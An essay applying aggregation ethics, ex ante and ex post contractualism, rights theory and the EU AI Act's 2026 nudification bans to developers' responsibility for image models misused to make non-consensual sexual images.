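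Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, replies that the view's internal logic is sound and that its core principles, once clarified, also apply beyond the simple cases. A defender might say that the same test applies to the newcomers to A and B, who have equal needs but face different competing claims. Those in A could reasonably press their claims against people facing severe impairment, while those in B could not press theirs against someone who is dying. This explains why rescuers might treat the two groups differently in Case 4, but the explanation is much harder to believe when a billion people are given no weight and one person with the same need decides the outcome.

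Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) extends Tomlin's criticism. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) restates Horton's dilemma using hospital wards and then answers it. In Hart's version, the harms are death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Two cases of each harm exactly balance one case of the next worse harm, but a lost finger is too minor to count against a death.

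On one side of the dilemma, a hospital must choose between a dying person in ward A and a thousand people about to lose a finger in ward B. It should help ward A. Then a hundred people about to lose a limb join ward A, and five join ward B. On some versions of limited aggregation, the five limbs in B outweigh the death in A, and the thousand fingers then outweigh the hundred limbs. The hospital should therefore switch to B, even though far more people at risk of losing a limb were added to A. Hart agrees that this result would be devastating.

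The other side concerns combining two choices into one. Taken separately, five lost limbs outweigh a death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. But suppose the hospital must help either the dying person and the hundred, or the five and the thousand. To avoid the result in the previous paragraph, it has to help the dying person and the hundred, even though it would help neither if the choices were separate.

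Hart proposes matching each claim with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. The hundred cases of paraplegia then offset the five lost limbs, nothing offsets the death, and the lost fingers are not counted. He accepts that two groups that would each lose separately can win together, and compares this to football, where the team with the better player in every position can still lose. In Tomlin's Case 4, matching by closeness would pair the ten mild impairments in A with the ten in B and leave the original decision unchanged.

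Horton objects that the right choice could then depend on something as trivial as whether a person's arms are long enough to press two buttons at once. Hart replies that arm length would not matter, because one should treat independent choices separately even if one can make them at the same moment. If choosing one group rules out choosing another, one should treat them as a single choice. His answer is convincing for that example, but it makes the result depend on how an agent divides up its decisions.

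Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* shows how serious that can be with three choices on successive days. Suppose 20 arms outweigh a life, 20 fingers outweigh an arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life. On Monday, one can save two lives or 40 arms. On Tuesday, one can save 80 arms or 1,600 fingers, and on Wednesday, 3,200 fingers or one life. Someone who judges each day separately saves 40 arms, 1,600 fingers and one life. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each.

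Wu denies that a series of permissible choices must lead to an outcome that one could permissibly choose all at once. Someone with no firm preference between tea and coffee may choose tea one day when the alternative is coffee plus a dollar, and coffee the next day when the alternative is tea plus a dollar. Each choice is reasonable, but she ends up with the same two drinks and two dollars less than if she had chosen the alternative each day. The example is a fair defence of limited aggregation against the charge of contradiction, but it gives no reason to judge each day separately when all three choices are known in advance.

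Matching by closeness answers Tomlin's strongest example and one side of Horton's dilemma, so these objections do not refute limited aggregation. But they show that it needs a more complicated rule than Voorhoeve's five steps, and that the rule will sometimes give odd results. Full aggregation is simpler and avoids these reversals, but its defenders must accept that enough football viewers could justify leaving Jones to suffer.

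### What carries over to releasing a model

If an image editor lets millions of people tidy up holiday photographs and lets some users make fake nude images of their colleagues, a full aggregator would compare only the total benefit and the total harm. On Voorhoeve's test, a person's claim counts against the victim's only if that person could permissibly put their own interest ahead of sparing a stranger the harm. Nobody could permissibly put a tidier photograph ahead of sparing a stranger sexual abuse, so the claims of people who want tidier photographs would not count against the victim's, even if there were ten million of them.

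But some users may have much more at stake than others, such as the disabled artist who can now work without volunteers, or someone who depends on a model for a living. Even on limited aggregation, their numbers matter if their claims are strong enough to be relevant. A developer would therefore need to know how many people would lose something serious, not just how many people use the model. As with the totals, only losses that result from the particular decision count.

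Victims' losses vary as well, so release decisions raise the problem of mixed groups. Suppose the strongest claim for release comes from users who would lose work without the model, and the strongest claim against it comes from women whose lives the images would wreck. Millions of other people would gain a little convenience from the model, and millions of women would worry a little about misuse. If we compare each claim only with the strongest claim on the other side, the small worries might count against lost work, while the small conveniences would be irrelevant beside the abuse. Hart's way of matching claims would avoid this imbalance by weighing the worries against the conveniences first.

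A developer also often has more options than Jones's rescuers. Tomlin criticizes applying Voorhoeve's rule to health budgets on similar grounds. A hospital with a million dollars can spend it all on two operations, all on headache pills, or some on each, so no two patients need be in direct competition. Withholding a model sets every user's claim against every victim's, but adding a filter may satisfy many claims on both sides.

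Anti-aggregation is difficult to apply to products with hundreds of millions of users. Almost any such product is likely to gravely harm someone, and under this view the developer could not release it unless someone else would suffer as badly without it. Few people hold makers of cars or telephones to that standard. People who reject the standard must either accept that enough small benefits can sometimes outweigh a grave harm, or argue that exposing people to a small risk of grave harm is different from inflicting it.

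The biggest difference between Jones's case and a release is that the rescuers are deciding whom to help and did not cause Jones's injury, while a developer is deciding whether to do something that will expose other people to harm. Voorhoeve limits his argument to public action against naturally occurring harms whose victims are certain, and Steuwer defends his version only for saving people, not for harming them. Tomlin notes that someone who would let one person die to prevent enough headaches need not think it permissible to kill for the same purpose.

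Most philosophers who reject consequentialism think it takes more to justify harming someone than to justify failing to help. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits in both law and ordinary morality, because serious injury prevents people from pursuing almost any aim. A closer parallel to a release would be a station that has not yet started its broadcast, where the staff know that switching on the transmitter will shock someone in the building. If the viewers' enjoyment could not justify leaving Jones in pain, it could hardly justify starting that broadcast. The parallel is still imperfect, because a developer usually harms people only through what users choose to do.

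## Risk to many and harm to someone

Nobody can identify the victims of an image model before its release, so a developer can describe the release as a small risk to each woman or as a grave harm to someone. For philosophers who compare individual claims one at a time, this choice often determines whether a risky activity is permissible.

### Ten million people under the flight paths

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) explains the disagreement with an example about air travel. Parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes and severely injure people on the ground. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses his left arm when debris hits him in his field.

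If ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of harm, the expected number of victims is 10. If their risks are independent, the chance that nobody gets hurt is about 1 in 22,000.

Ex ante contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, so they multiply a possible loss by its probability. Ex post contractualists give full weight to the loss they expect someone to suffer, even though they cannot yet identify that person. Both groups judge the policy before it takes effect, since "ex post" refers to the expected outcome rather than an observed one.

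Suppose losing an arm is a loss of 1,000 units and never being able to fly is a loss of ten. Ex ante, each person on the ground has a complaint of 0.001 against air travel, while each would-be passenger has a complaint of ten against a ban, so flights should go ahead. Ex post, somebody on the ground has a complaint of 1,000, so they should not. If *p* is the risk to each person, *L* the loss to a victim and *B* the benefit to a user, the two views disagree whenever

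*pL* < *B* < *L*.

The number of passengers does not appear in this formula, because contractualists do not add up the passengers' benefits.

The risk from image tools may be far higher than one in a million. If a sexual image is 1,000 times as bad for a woman as losing the tool would be for a user, even the ex ante view counts against release once her risk exceeds 1 in 1,000. The survey rate of 2.2% for AI-generated intimate images is well above that, although it covers all tools, not a single one, and includes people who may have suffered little. So a developer cannot assume that discounting a woman's complaint by its probability will make it negligible.

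### Reasons for and against discounting

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) with an example that Rüger examines in detail in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is capacity to make only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying from the virus, so about 1,000 would die.

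Frick asks what we would choose if we cared only about one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine gives her 8 and the risky one an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The risky vaccine is better for Ann and for every other child, so whoever chooses it can tell each child that it was the best choice for them. An ex post contractualist would have to choose the safe vaccine, because a death is worse than a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but changed his mind, and he credits Frick's work.

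Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes another of Frick's arguments. If a girl called Clara were the only child at risk, it would make sense for her to take the risky vaccine, and she would have no complaint if she were unlucky. Frick finds it odd that she would gain a complaint because other children took the same risk.

That argument works well when the gamble is good for everyone who takes it. But Jeb gets nothing from air travel, and a woman who never uses image tools gets nothing from a new one. An ex ante contractualist may still conclude that the small risks to Jeb and the woman matter less than other people's benefits, but cannot tell either of them that the risk was in their own interest.

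Sophia Reibetanz argues for the ex post view with the case of an unexploded mine, which Suikkanen retells. A hundred labourers are about to till a field, and one of them is certain to hit the mine. Only one villager can remove it, and she will catch pneumonia if she goes out to do so. The injury from the mine is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. On the ex ante view, each labourer has a 1% chance of that injury, so his complaint is a tenth as strong as hers and she is permitted to leave the mine there. Reibetanz thinks this is wrong because everyone knows that one labourer will bear the whole injury, and not knowing which one is no reason to give it less weight.

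Rüger makes a similar point with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thick glass. You must choose whether their captor shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. The thick glass would stop the bullets, but its splinters would disfigure the people inside and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, you should spare her on both views. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the captor shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why making the glass opaque should change what you ought to do.

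A defender of the ex ante view could reply that each hostage had reason to want that choice, since none of them knew which box was theirs. This is fair, but it again depends on everyone having the same prospects.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) takes a position between the two views and illustrates it with examples from Michael Otsuka. In one, a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic trait. Nobody knows who that is, but the person already faces certain death, so Steuwer counts their complaint in full. In another, a giant roulette wheel picks one of 40 million Californians to die by genuine chance. Before the wheel spins, nobody faces more than a tiny risk, so Steuwer discounts each person's complaint.

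If Steuwer is right, a developer may discount the losses of people whom users will pick more or less by chance, but should not discount the loss of a girl whose classmate has already decided to make pictures of her as soon as he finds a tool. In practice the developer cannot tell the two kinds of victim apart, and it is debatable whether a person's future choice is a matter of chance in the way the spin of a roulette wheel is.

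### Women who use the tools that endanger them

Endörfer focuses on activities that give one group all the benefits and another only the risk. Frick calls such cases "competitive at the ex ante stage". Endörfer grants that this division is a simplification, but argues that in many real activities one group can expect to gain on balance and another to lose.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends first identifying who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, and notes that one person can have several of these roles. For example, a woman who restores family photographs with an image model both benefits from the model and is at risk from it.

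Suppose the tool is worth one unit to each user, a sexual image harms the victim by 1,000 units, and most women have a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a victim. Each of these women has an expected loss of 0.1, so she gains 0.9 on balance if she uses the tool and loses 0.1 if she doesn't. A politician or performer whose risk is 1 in 100 loses nine units on balance even if she uses the tool. These invented numbers show why women can be on both sides of Endörfer's division.

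The division is clearer when the developer is deciding whether to add a filter. A woman who restores photographs would keep nearly all her benefit if the model refused to undress people, so leaving the filter out exposes her to more risk for almost no benefit. For that decision, most women are in much the same position as Jeb. Both views support the filter if it takes little away from other users, because people at risk can reasonably reject a policy when a safer one would provide a similar benefit.

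Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the ex ante view usually leads to the same policies as adding up everyone's gains and losses. If people have roughly equal chances of winning and losing, the policy with the best prospects for each person is roughly the one with the highest total. She allows for exceptions when people know beforehand that the risks are uneven, as they are with sexual images. The ex ante view can be quite strict in such cases. Morgan-Knapp (2015) uses the view in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* to argue that regulators should permit a beneficial but risky activity only if they expect it to leave nobody worse off. By that standard, the women who never use the tool could object to its release even though their expected loss is only 0.1.

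### Whether the ex post view forbids too much

If one expected grave injury is enough to rule out an activity, very little may remain permissible. Someone will die on almost any large road network, and users will abuse almost any popular image editor. Fried argues that almost any rule for useful but risky conduct will leave somebody badly hurt, and that anyone who knew in advance that they would be that person would reject the rule. Elizabeth Ashford similarly objects that avoiding every remote risk to people who do not benefit would be extremely burdensome.

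Endörfer replies that the ex post view restricts only foreseeable harm. He calls a harm foreseeable if each of *n* people has a roughly 1/*n* probability of suffering it or, in other words, if it is nearly certain that at least one of them will. These tests do not quite match, because when the risks are independent, a 1/*n* probability for each person gives only about a 63% chance of at least one victim. A sharp threshold could also let a developer release a model in one small country after another, staying below the threshold each time.

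Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should instead discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that nobody suffers harm. With a 63% chance of at least one victim, the complaint would have 63% of its full weight. This removes the sharp threshold but makes little difference for a popular image model, because the chance of at least one victim is close to 100%.

Endörfer also points out that a ban can cause harms as grave as those it prevents. Letting ambulances drive through red lights may kill one pedestrian, but if making them wait would kill two patients, the additional death justifies letting them through. The same reasoning would not justify running a red light to deliver medicine for a cold. It might justify releasing a model that helped doctors save lives, but it would not justify releasing one that only retouched holiday photographs.

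Endörfer's main reply is that compensation can remove the objection. If someone fully compensates Jeb for his loss, people who would miss out on flying have the strongest complaint, and air travel may go ahead. When compensation is impossible and the benefits are minor, Endörfer accepts strict requirements, such as keeping flight paths away from homes if falling debris is likely to kill someone. Many people will find that too demanding, though rerouting flights is much less drastic than abolishing them.

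Suikkanen proposes a combined view that counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they live with. A victim of image abuse would have a complaint about the harm she suffered, and a woman who escaped the abuse would still have one about having lived under the threat.

### Fifty cents for a lost arm

Ex ante contractualists have more difficulty explaining what anyone owes Jeb after his injury. Endörfer compares two schemes. One pays $500,000 to each person hit by debris, an amount he assumes makes up for the injury. The other pays 50 cents to everyone under the flight paths and nothing more to the victims. Both schemes have an expected value of 50 cents per person and an expected cost of $5 million. If the flat payment rose to a dollar, people who cared only about expected value would prefer that scheme. An ex ante contractualist would then have no reason to give Jeb more than his dollar,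 which Endörfer considers callous.

One reply is that everyone has a general duty to help people in trouble. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only emergency care, Jeb still loses much of his livelihood. If it requires help worth $500,000, ex post contractualists can also rely on it to permit air travel, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage of forbidding less.

Another reply is that people are risk averse and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer thinks a large enough flat payment, such as $10,000, would persuade them to give it up. He adds that the higher total cost need not matter to contractualists if many people share it. But paying $10,000 to ten million people would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of 100 million passengers. A scheme that pays only the victims would cost each passenger five cents, so each would have a serious complaint against the flat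 payment. Endörfer's objection is stronger with a smaller sum. Most people would probably accept a few dollars to give up cover against a one-in-a-million risk, and Jeb would then have only those few dollars after losing an arm.

A defender of the ex ante view could use it only to decide which risks are permissible, and base the duty to victims on another principle. Fried also treats compensation as a separate question. Jeb would then be compensated, but the ex ante view would not explain why he should be.

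### A film star and an unknown schoolgirl

Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that societies spend far more on rescuing people they can identify, such as trapped miners, than on preventing deaths among people nobody can name. He finds the difference hard to defend because the suffering is the same, but suggests that we may have slightly stronger duties to people we can identify, much as we do to friends and neighbours.

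The developer of an image model can predict that users will target a particular film star but not which schoolgirls they will target. Suppose the star's risk is 90% and each schoolgirl's is 1 in 10,000. Ex ante, each person's complaint is discounted by the probability of harm, so if a picture would harm them equally, the star's complaint is 9,000 times as strong as any one girl's. If it would harm the girl ten times as much, the star's would still be 900 times as strong. Ex post, the complaint of a schoolgirl who becomes a victim is not discounted, and it is stronger than the star's if the picture harms her more.

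If a developer could protect only one of these two people, protecting the star would probably prevent more harm. But comparing the star with one schoolgirl ignores how many schoolgirls there are. If 1,000 celebrities each have a 50% risk and ten million schoolgirls each have a 1 in 10,000 risk, the expected number of victims is 500 celebrities and 1,000 schoolgirls. A developer that protected only the celebrities would miss two thirds of the expected victims. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the choice between saving those most at risk and saving the greater number. John argues that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many such cases but may not fit all of them.

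Hansson gives an example in which the person most at risk has an especially strong claim to protection. To stop a gas leak, a factory can either send in its only repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas outside, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and ten if he does not. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still spare the repairman, because sending him in would be unfair to him. Sparing him would be hard to justify to the families of the ten or so neighbours who would probably die. Each neighbour who dies loses as much as the repairman would, even though nobody could have known beforehand which neighbours would die.

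Developers seldom have to choose between blocking a star's name and adding a general filter, because blocking a name takes little effort and they can do both. The star has a strong complaint if the developer knows that users will target her and does not block her name. Her complaint does not weaken the schoolgirl's complaint if there is no general filter.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people and asks what could override it. It isn't enough that the total benefits exceed the total risks, because that would let some people gain at others' expense. But if every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, anyone who did not benefit from other people's driving could stop all traffic.

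Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Drivers put each other at risk, and each gains from being allowed to drive. People can also exchange different risks. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never uses, but use the product of a distant factory that puts its neighbours at risk. Such a system could still be unfair if one class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off for it. Hansson concludes that a person should be exposed to a risk only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

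Women and men do not exchange equal risks when they use image tools, because users mostly sexualise women. A developer could reply that these women benefit from AI elsewhere, such as at work or in medicine. Hansson's rule allows risks to be exchanged for benefits in this way, but requires that women get a fair share of the advantages. In the American survey of what AI tools are worth to their users, men valued the tools somewhat more than women did, so the survey gives no sign that women gain more to make up for their greater risk. The thesis *Competing claims, risk and ambiguity* argues that people have a distinct complaint of unfairness when others are better off at their expense.

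The weakness of Hansson's rule is that it does not specify what counts as one system. If the system is AI as a whole, almost any harmful feature could pass because the rest of the technology is so useful. The rule protects people better if developers apply it separately to each feature they could remove. Most women gain nothing from a model's ability to undress people in photographs, so this feature would fail.

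### Compensation when money repairs little

Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, argues that society may impose risks only if victims receive compensation, and that everyone who benefits from a risk should share the cost. For an image model, this could mean a small charge on every user. If a hypothetical model had 100 million users and 10,000 victims, paying each victim $50,000 would cost $5 per user, which suggests that compensation need not be expensive for users.

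The person who makes a sexual image has done something wrong, unlike anyone in the air-travel case, so he should arguably pay before other users do. A fund could cover victims who cannot find their abuser or whose abuser has no money.

It may also be impossible to tell which model he used. Hansson describes a similar problem with chemicals. One chemical gives a very rare cancer to five in every 1,000 people exposed to it, so doctors can identify the victims. Another raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15 in every 1,000. It also harms five people, but nobody can tell which five of the 15 they are. A new image model can likewise add to the number of victims without anyone knowing which of them it harmed. A common fund financed by several developers could compensate victims without tracing each image to a model.

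Endörfer uses Robert Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off than she would otherwise have been. A victim of image abuse could use money for therapy, legal help or a change of school, or to pay someone to search for and report copies. Paying for removal may also reduce the harm itself by limiting how many people see the picture. But no payment can make her classmates forget it or assure her that every copy is gone.

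Endörfer holds that death cannot be compensated, and lists severe trauma among the outcomes that should rule out an activity if foreseeable. So for victims who never recover, a compensation fund would not remove the ex post objection to a release. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues that compensation necessarily fails when a risk is irreversible, and that this creates a collective duty to regulate the risk fairly beforehand. A developer should therefore not treat such a fund as a substitute for filters.

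Some conduct is also wrong even when the person responsible fully compensates the victim. In Endörfer's example, someone points a six-chambered gun loaded with five rounds at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and then pays for the injury. The stranger can still object to the act itself. A woman could object in the same way if a man made sexual images of her and then offered her money.

A payment can mean more to a victim if it comes with an apology. Hayenhjelm (2019), in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, distinguishes payments that express regret from those that only make up for a loss, and argues that payments of the first kind can be enough for moral repair. A settlement in which a company denied all fault would be unlikely to qualify as an apology of this kind. Even a sincere apology would not ensure that the victim recovered.

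It is unclear whether any developer of an image model has paid people whom its users depicted in sexualised images, or funded support for them. Companies often settle disputes confidentially, so some payments might never become public. A scheme that required victims to apply would miss those who never learn of the images, and probably many who tell nobody.

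## Rights, and responsibility for what users do

If a man makes sexual pictures of a colleague without asking her, she can object even if he shows them to nobody and offers her money when she finds out. One explanation is that she has a right to decide how other people use her likeness sexually. On this view, his enjoyment of the pictures has no weight against her loss, because he was never entitled to it.

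### A right as a limit on weighing

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "side constraints" for rights that rule out an action instead of being weighed against its benefits. Someone furnishing a flat on a small budget compares shops but does not consider burgling a neighbour, even though that would cost nothing. If using a woman's likeness sexually without her consent violates her rights, nobody needs to show that such a picture does more harm than good before calling it wrong.

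Like a right, limited aggregation stops many small benefits from outweighing a grave loss, but it gives people stronger claims the more they stand to lose. A woman who never learns of a picture of her may therefore have only a weak claim. Her right, however, does not depend on how much she suffers. It also holds against people with a lot to gain, such as a man who earns his living by selling such pictures.

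A sceptic can ask where the right begins. Most people think a man may imagine a colleague naked without violating her rights, and some would say the same of a rough sketch that he throws away. A generated picture that he deletes at once seems to add little to the fantasy. Defenders of the right can answer that other people can see a realistic picture, copy it and mistake it for a photograph, so by making one he has taken control of something that should be hers. This answer is weaker for cartoons and for pictures that never leave his computer.

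Few people think that rights hold whatever the consequences. Even Nozick left open whether preventing a catastrophe could justify violating them. Someone who accepts that exception can still deny that it covers small benefits, such as tidier holiday photographs, however many people receive them.

One could instead treat the right as a goal and try to minimize the total number of violations. Suppose a company wants to train a detector for nudified pictures and could produce thousands of examples by nudifying photographs of women without their consent. If the detector would prevent more violations than the company committed, someone who cared only about the total would approve. Nozick would object that those women's rights limit what the company may do to them for other women's benefit. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem, as Li and colleagues did by using pictures of fictional women.

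### One violation among a billion good uses

Suppose people will use an image system a billion times, and one of those uses will produce a sexual picture of a real woman who did not consent. If her right forbade everyone from doing anything that leads to its violation, the developer could not release the system. No one could sell cameras, pencils or scissors either, since people have used all of them to sexualise women without their consent.

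A right this strict has to be a right against particular acts by particular people. The user has a duty not to make the picture, and can always fulfil that duty by not asking for it. The developer of a popular tool cannot guarantee that no user will ever misuse it, and can only take care to prevent this by adding filters, watching for abuse and withdrawing features likely to be misused.

The developer still has to do some weighing, because how much care it owes depends on how likely harm is and how burdensome precautions are. It compares the violations a precaution would prevent with the burden on legitimate users, which is a narrower exercise than adding up everyone's gains and losses. This comparison leaves out what abusers would pay for their pictures, which an estimate of consumer surplus would include. A billion good uses also do not excuse a missing filter if most of them would have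 happened with the filter in place.

Suppose a filter would stop every abusive request but also refuse one harmless request in 1,000. In the system with a single violation, it would refuse about a million harmless requests to prevent one picture, and the developer could reasonably look for a more precise filter. If 3% of uses were abusive, roughly the share that the Delft researchers found in Grok's public conversations, the system would produce 30 million violations. The same filter would then stop about 31 abusive requests for each harmless one it refused, and the developer could not defend leaving it out.

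The woman's right against the man who made the picture does not weaken, however popular the system is. She also has a right to reasonable care from the developer. If a cheap and accurate filter would have protected her, she can complain that it was missing, even if she was the only victim. This is a reply to the objection that a right is worth little if it weakens as the number of good uses grows.

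### Doing, enabling and failing to prevent

A man who uses a tool to turn a woman's photograph into a nude image harms her. Someone who gave him the tool enabled the harm, and a friend who watched and said nothing failed to prevent it. If doing harm requires more justification than failing to prevent it, it is hard to say where enabling harm falls between the two, because enabling covers both the shop that sold the man his computer and the accomplice who showed him how to use the tool.

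A developer that publishes a model's weights enables what users later do with them, but it takes no part in making any particular picture and usually never hears of it. With a hosted model, the user chooses the photograph and the request, but the developer's own computers produce and deliver the picture, much as a print shop prints what customers send in. A clerk who read an order for fake nudes of a named woman and printed them anyway would be taking part in the abuse. The company hosting an image model does not knowingly take part in the same way, because no employee reads each request. That excuse becomes much weaker if the company learns that its system regularly fulfils such requests and leaves the system as it is.

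Leaving out a filter is also more than a failure to come to someone's aid, because the developer put the risky system into people's hands. A passer-by who sees a dangerous dog on the loose may have some duty to warn people, but the dog's owner has a much stronger one, even if somebody else opened the gate. The developer is more like the owner, even when a user causes the harm.

### When a user's wrongdoing shields the supplier

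Courts in English-speaking countries have often held that when one person freely and deliberately does wrong, this breaks the chain of causation leading back to another. The rule reflects the moral idea that adults are responsible for their own choices, and that ordinary trade would be impossible if every seller were responsible for what every buyer did. xAI has similarly directed some of its response at users, and has begun suing people who it alleges got around Grok's safeguards to make sexual images without consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

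A supplier can be at fault even when the user is fully to blame for the harm. If a hotel gives a room key to anyone who asks and a thief uses one, the thief is fully to blame for the theft, but the hotel is still at fault for its carelessness. The user's choice excuses the supplier less when the user is a child. A 13-year-old who makes a fake nude image of a classmate does wrong, but people generally expect anyone who supplies things to children to allow for their poor judgement.

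Comparing three products shows when a supplier can reasonably point to the user.

| | Camera | General image editor | Purpose-built nudification tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier foresee abuse? | Yes, but only in general | Yes, and a host can see it happening | Yes, because customers come for it |
| What share of use is abusive? | Tiny | Small, but it varies by product | Probably most |
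| How easily can the supplier prevent it? | With great difficulty | Fairly easily while it hosts the model | Completely, by not offering the tool |

Foreseeing misuse is not enough by itself to make a company responsible for it, since any camera maker knows that some customers will photograph people secretly. Foreseeability matters more when it is more specific. A company that knows only that abuse will happen somewhere can take general precautions, but 50 reports about the same feature would show it where to act.

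The share of abusive use affects what everyone else would lose if the supplier withdrew the product, but it is a poor guide to the number of victims. In a hypothetical example, people make a billion edits a month with a general editor and 0.1% are abusive, which is a million abusive pictures. A nudification tool that produces 500,000 pictures a month, 90% of them abusive, accounts for 450,000. The general editor can therefore do more damage. Its low share of abuse is a good reason to keep it on the market, but doesn't justify leaving out a filter.

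For the general-purpose image editor, how easily the developer can prevent misuse therefore matters most. The developer of a hosted editor can block requests to undress people in uploaded photographs and still let users restore old ones, whereas a camera cannot detect whether its subject has consented, and one designed to check would be useless for most purposes. The developer's appeal to the user's free choice is weak when the developer could have kept that choice from having any effect, with little loss to others.

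The supplier of a nudification tool has almost no excuse for what its users do. Some customers may want pictures of themselves, but a supplier that wanted only those customers would check who was in the photograph. Suppliers can also relabel such a tool as an aid for fashion designers, so what the tool does and who buys it are better evidence of its purpose than its advertising.

### The EU's two prohibitions

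EU law now makes a similar distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, by adding two practices to the banned list in Article 5. Both prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

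Point (ba) of the amended article covers AI systems that generate or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. Nobody may put such a system on the market, put it into service or use it without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) sets the same rule for child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law recognises a legitimate reason for producing it.

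A new paragraph 1a then limits who breaks these rules. A provider, meaning a company that offers a system, does so in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", a user can get it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct misuse that people observe or report.

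A deployer, meaning someone who uses a system in an organisation or profession, breaks the rules only by using it for the purpose of making such material, so generating a nude by accident is not a violation.

The recitals, which introduce the regulation and help courts interpret it, give the reasons for the bans. Recital 10 cites the widespread use of systems that make this material. Recital 11 describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, particularly against women, and cites victims' dignity, autonomy and private life. Recital 13 allows for legitimate testing, including attempts to make a system misbehave to check its safeguards, where national law provides a defence. That could spare developers in Europe the legal obstacle to testing that developers face in the United States. In recital 14, the legislators argue that the bans restrict free expression and business no more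 than necessary.

A provider whose product exists to nudify people without their consent cannot defend it by pointing to the number of satisfied customers. Its position resembles that of someone with a duty not to violate a right, while the provider of a general image editor has something closer to a duty of care. The imaginary system with one violation in a billion uses would probably be lawful, because an image that nobody could obtain again is not a reproducible outcome. Even if someone could reproduce it, the provider would comply with the law as long as its safeguards were good enough.

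It is unclear how effective the safeguards must be. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood if they match the state of the art. If safeguards blocked 98.4% of attempts, the rate OpenAI measured for Sora 2, a million attempts would still produce 16,000 videos. A regulator could consider that rate reliable and still find the number of videos unacceptable.

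Tools built to make consensual sexual images can remain legal. Under Recital 12, their providers should get consent from the person in the picture and be able to prove it. This would rule out the usual nudification app, where customers can upload anyone's photograph, but would allow a service where adults make pictures of themselves after verifying their identity.

It is less clear whether the ban covers private users. Stanciuc writes that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. A man who uses an app at home to nudify a colleague therefore probably does not break Article 5. He may break a criminal law instead, but Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), writing for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch in *Addition to the AI Act*, point out that national laws on the subject differ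 widely.

### What developers of open weights must do

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from the bans in Article 5. A developer that publishes an image model must therefore consider whether users can make it produce prohibited material without significant technical modification.

A removable filter like Stable Diffusion's would probably not be adequate on its own. Recital 12 requires providers to allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, and removing a filter by changing one line of code is hardly a significant modification. The recital lists cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse requests as possible measures. Since users can undo refusal training fairly cheaply, a cautious developer would concentrate on cleaning the data before publishing the model.

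Fine-tuning is the difficult case because it changes the model's weights, which sounds like a significant technical modification, yet it can be quick and cheap. Users may only need to download the result of someone else's fine-tuning. If courts treat fine-tuning as significant, a developer that removed pornography from its training data faces little legal risk from what others add later. If they do not, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were the best it could reasonably provide, even though determined users can defeat them.

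Whoever adds the missing ability and offers the result as a nudification app becomes the provider of a new system with a prohibited purpose. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued for this outcome while the law was in draft. They wanted liability to fall on the person who removes the safeguards, as long as the original developer had taken reasonable precautions.

The AI Act also treats a model as only one component of an AI system. A developer that publishes only weights, with no interface or other software, might argue that it has not put a system on the market. Recital 12 refers to open-source releases when it discusses corrective measures, so the legislators expected the ban to apply to some of these releases, but it isn't clear which ones.

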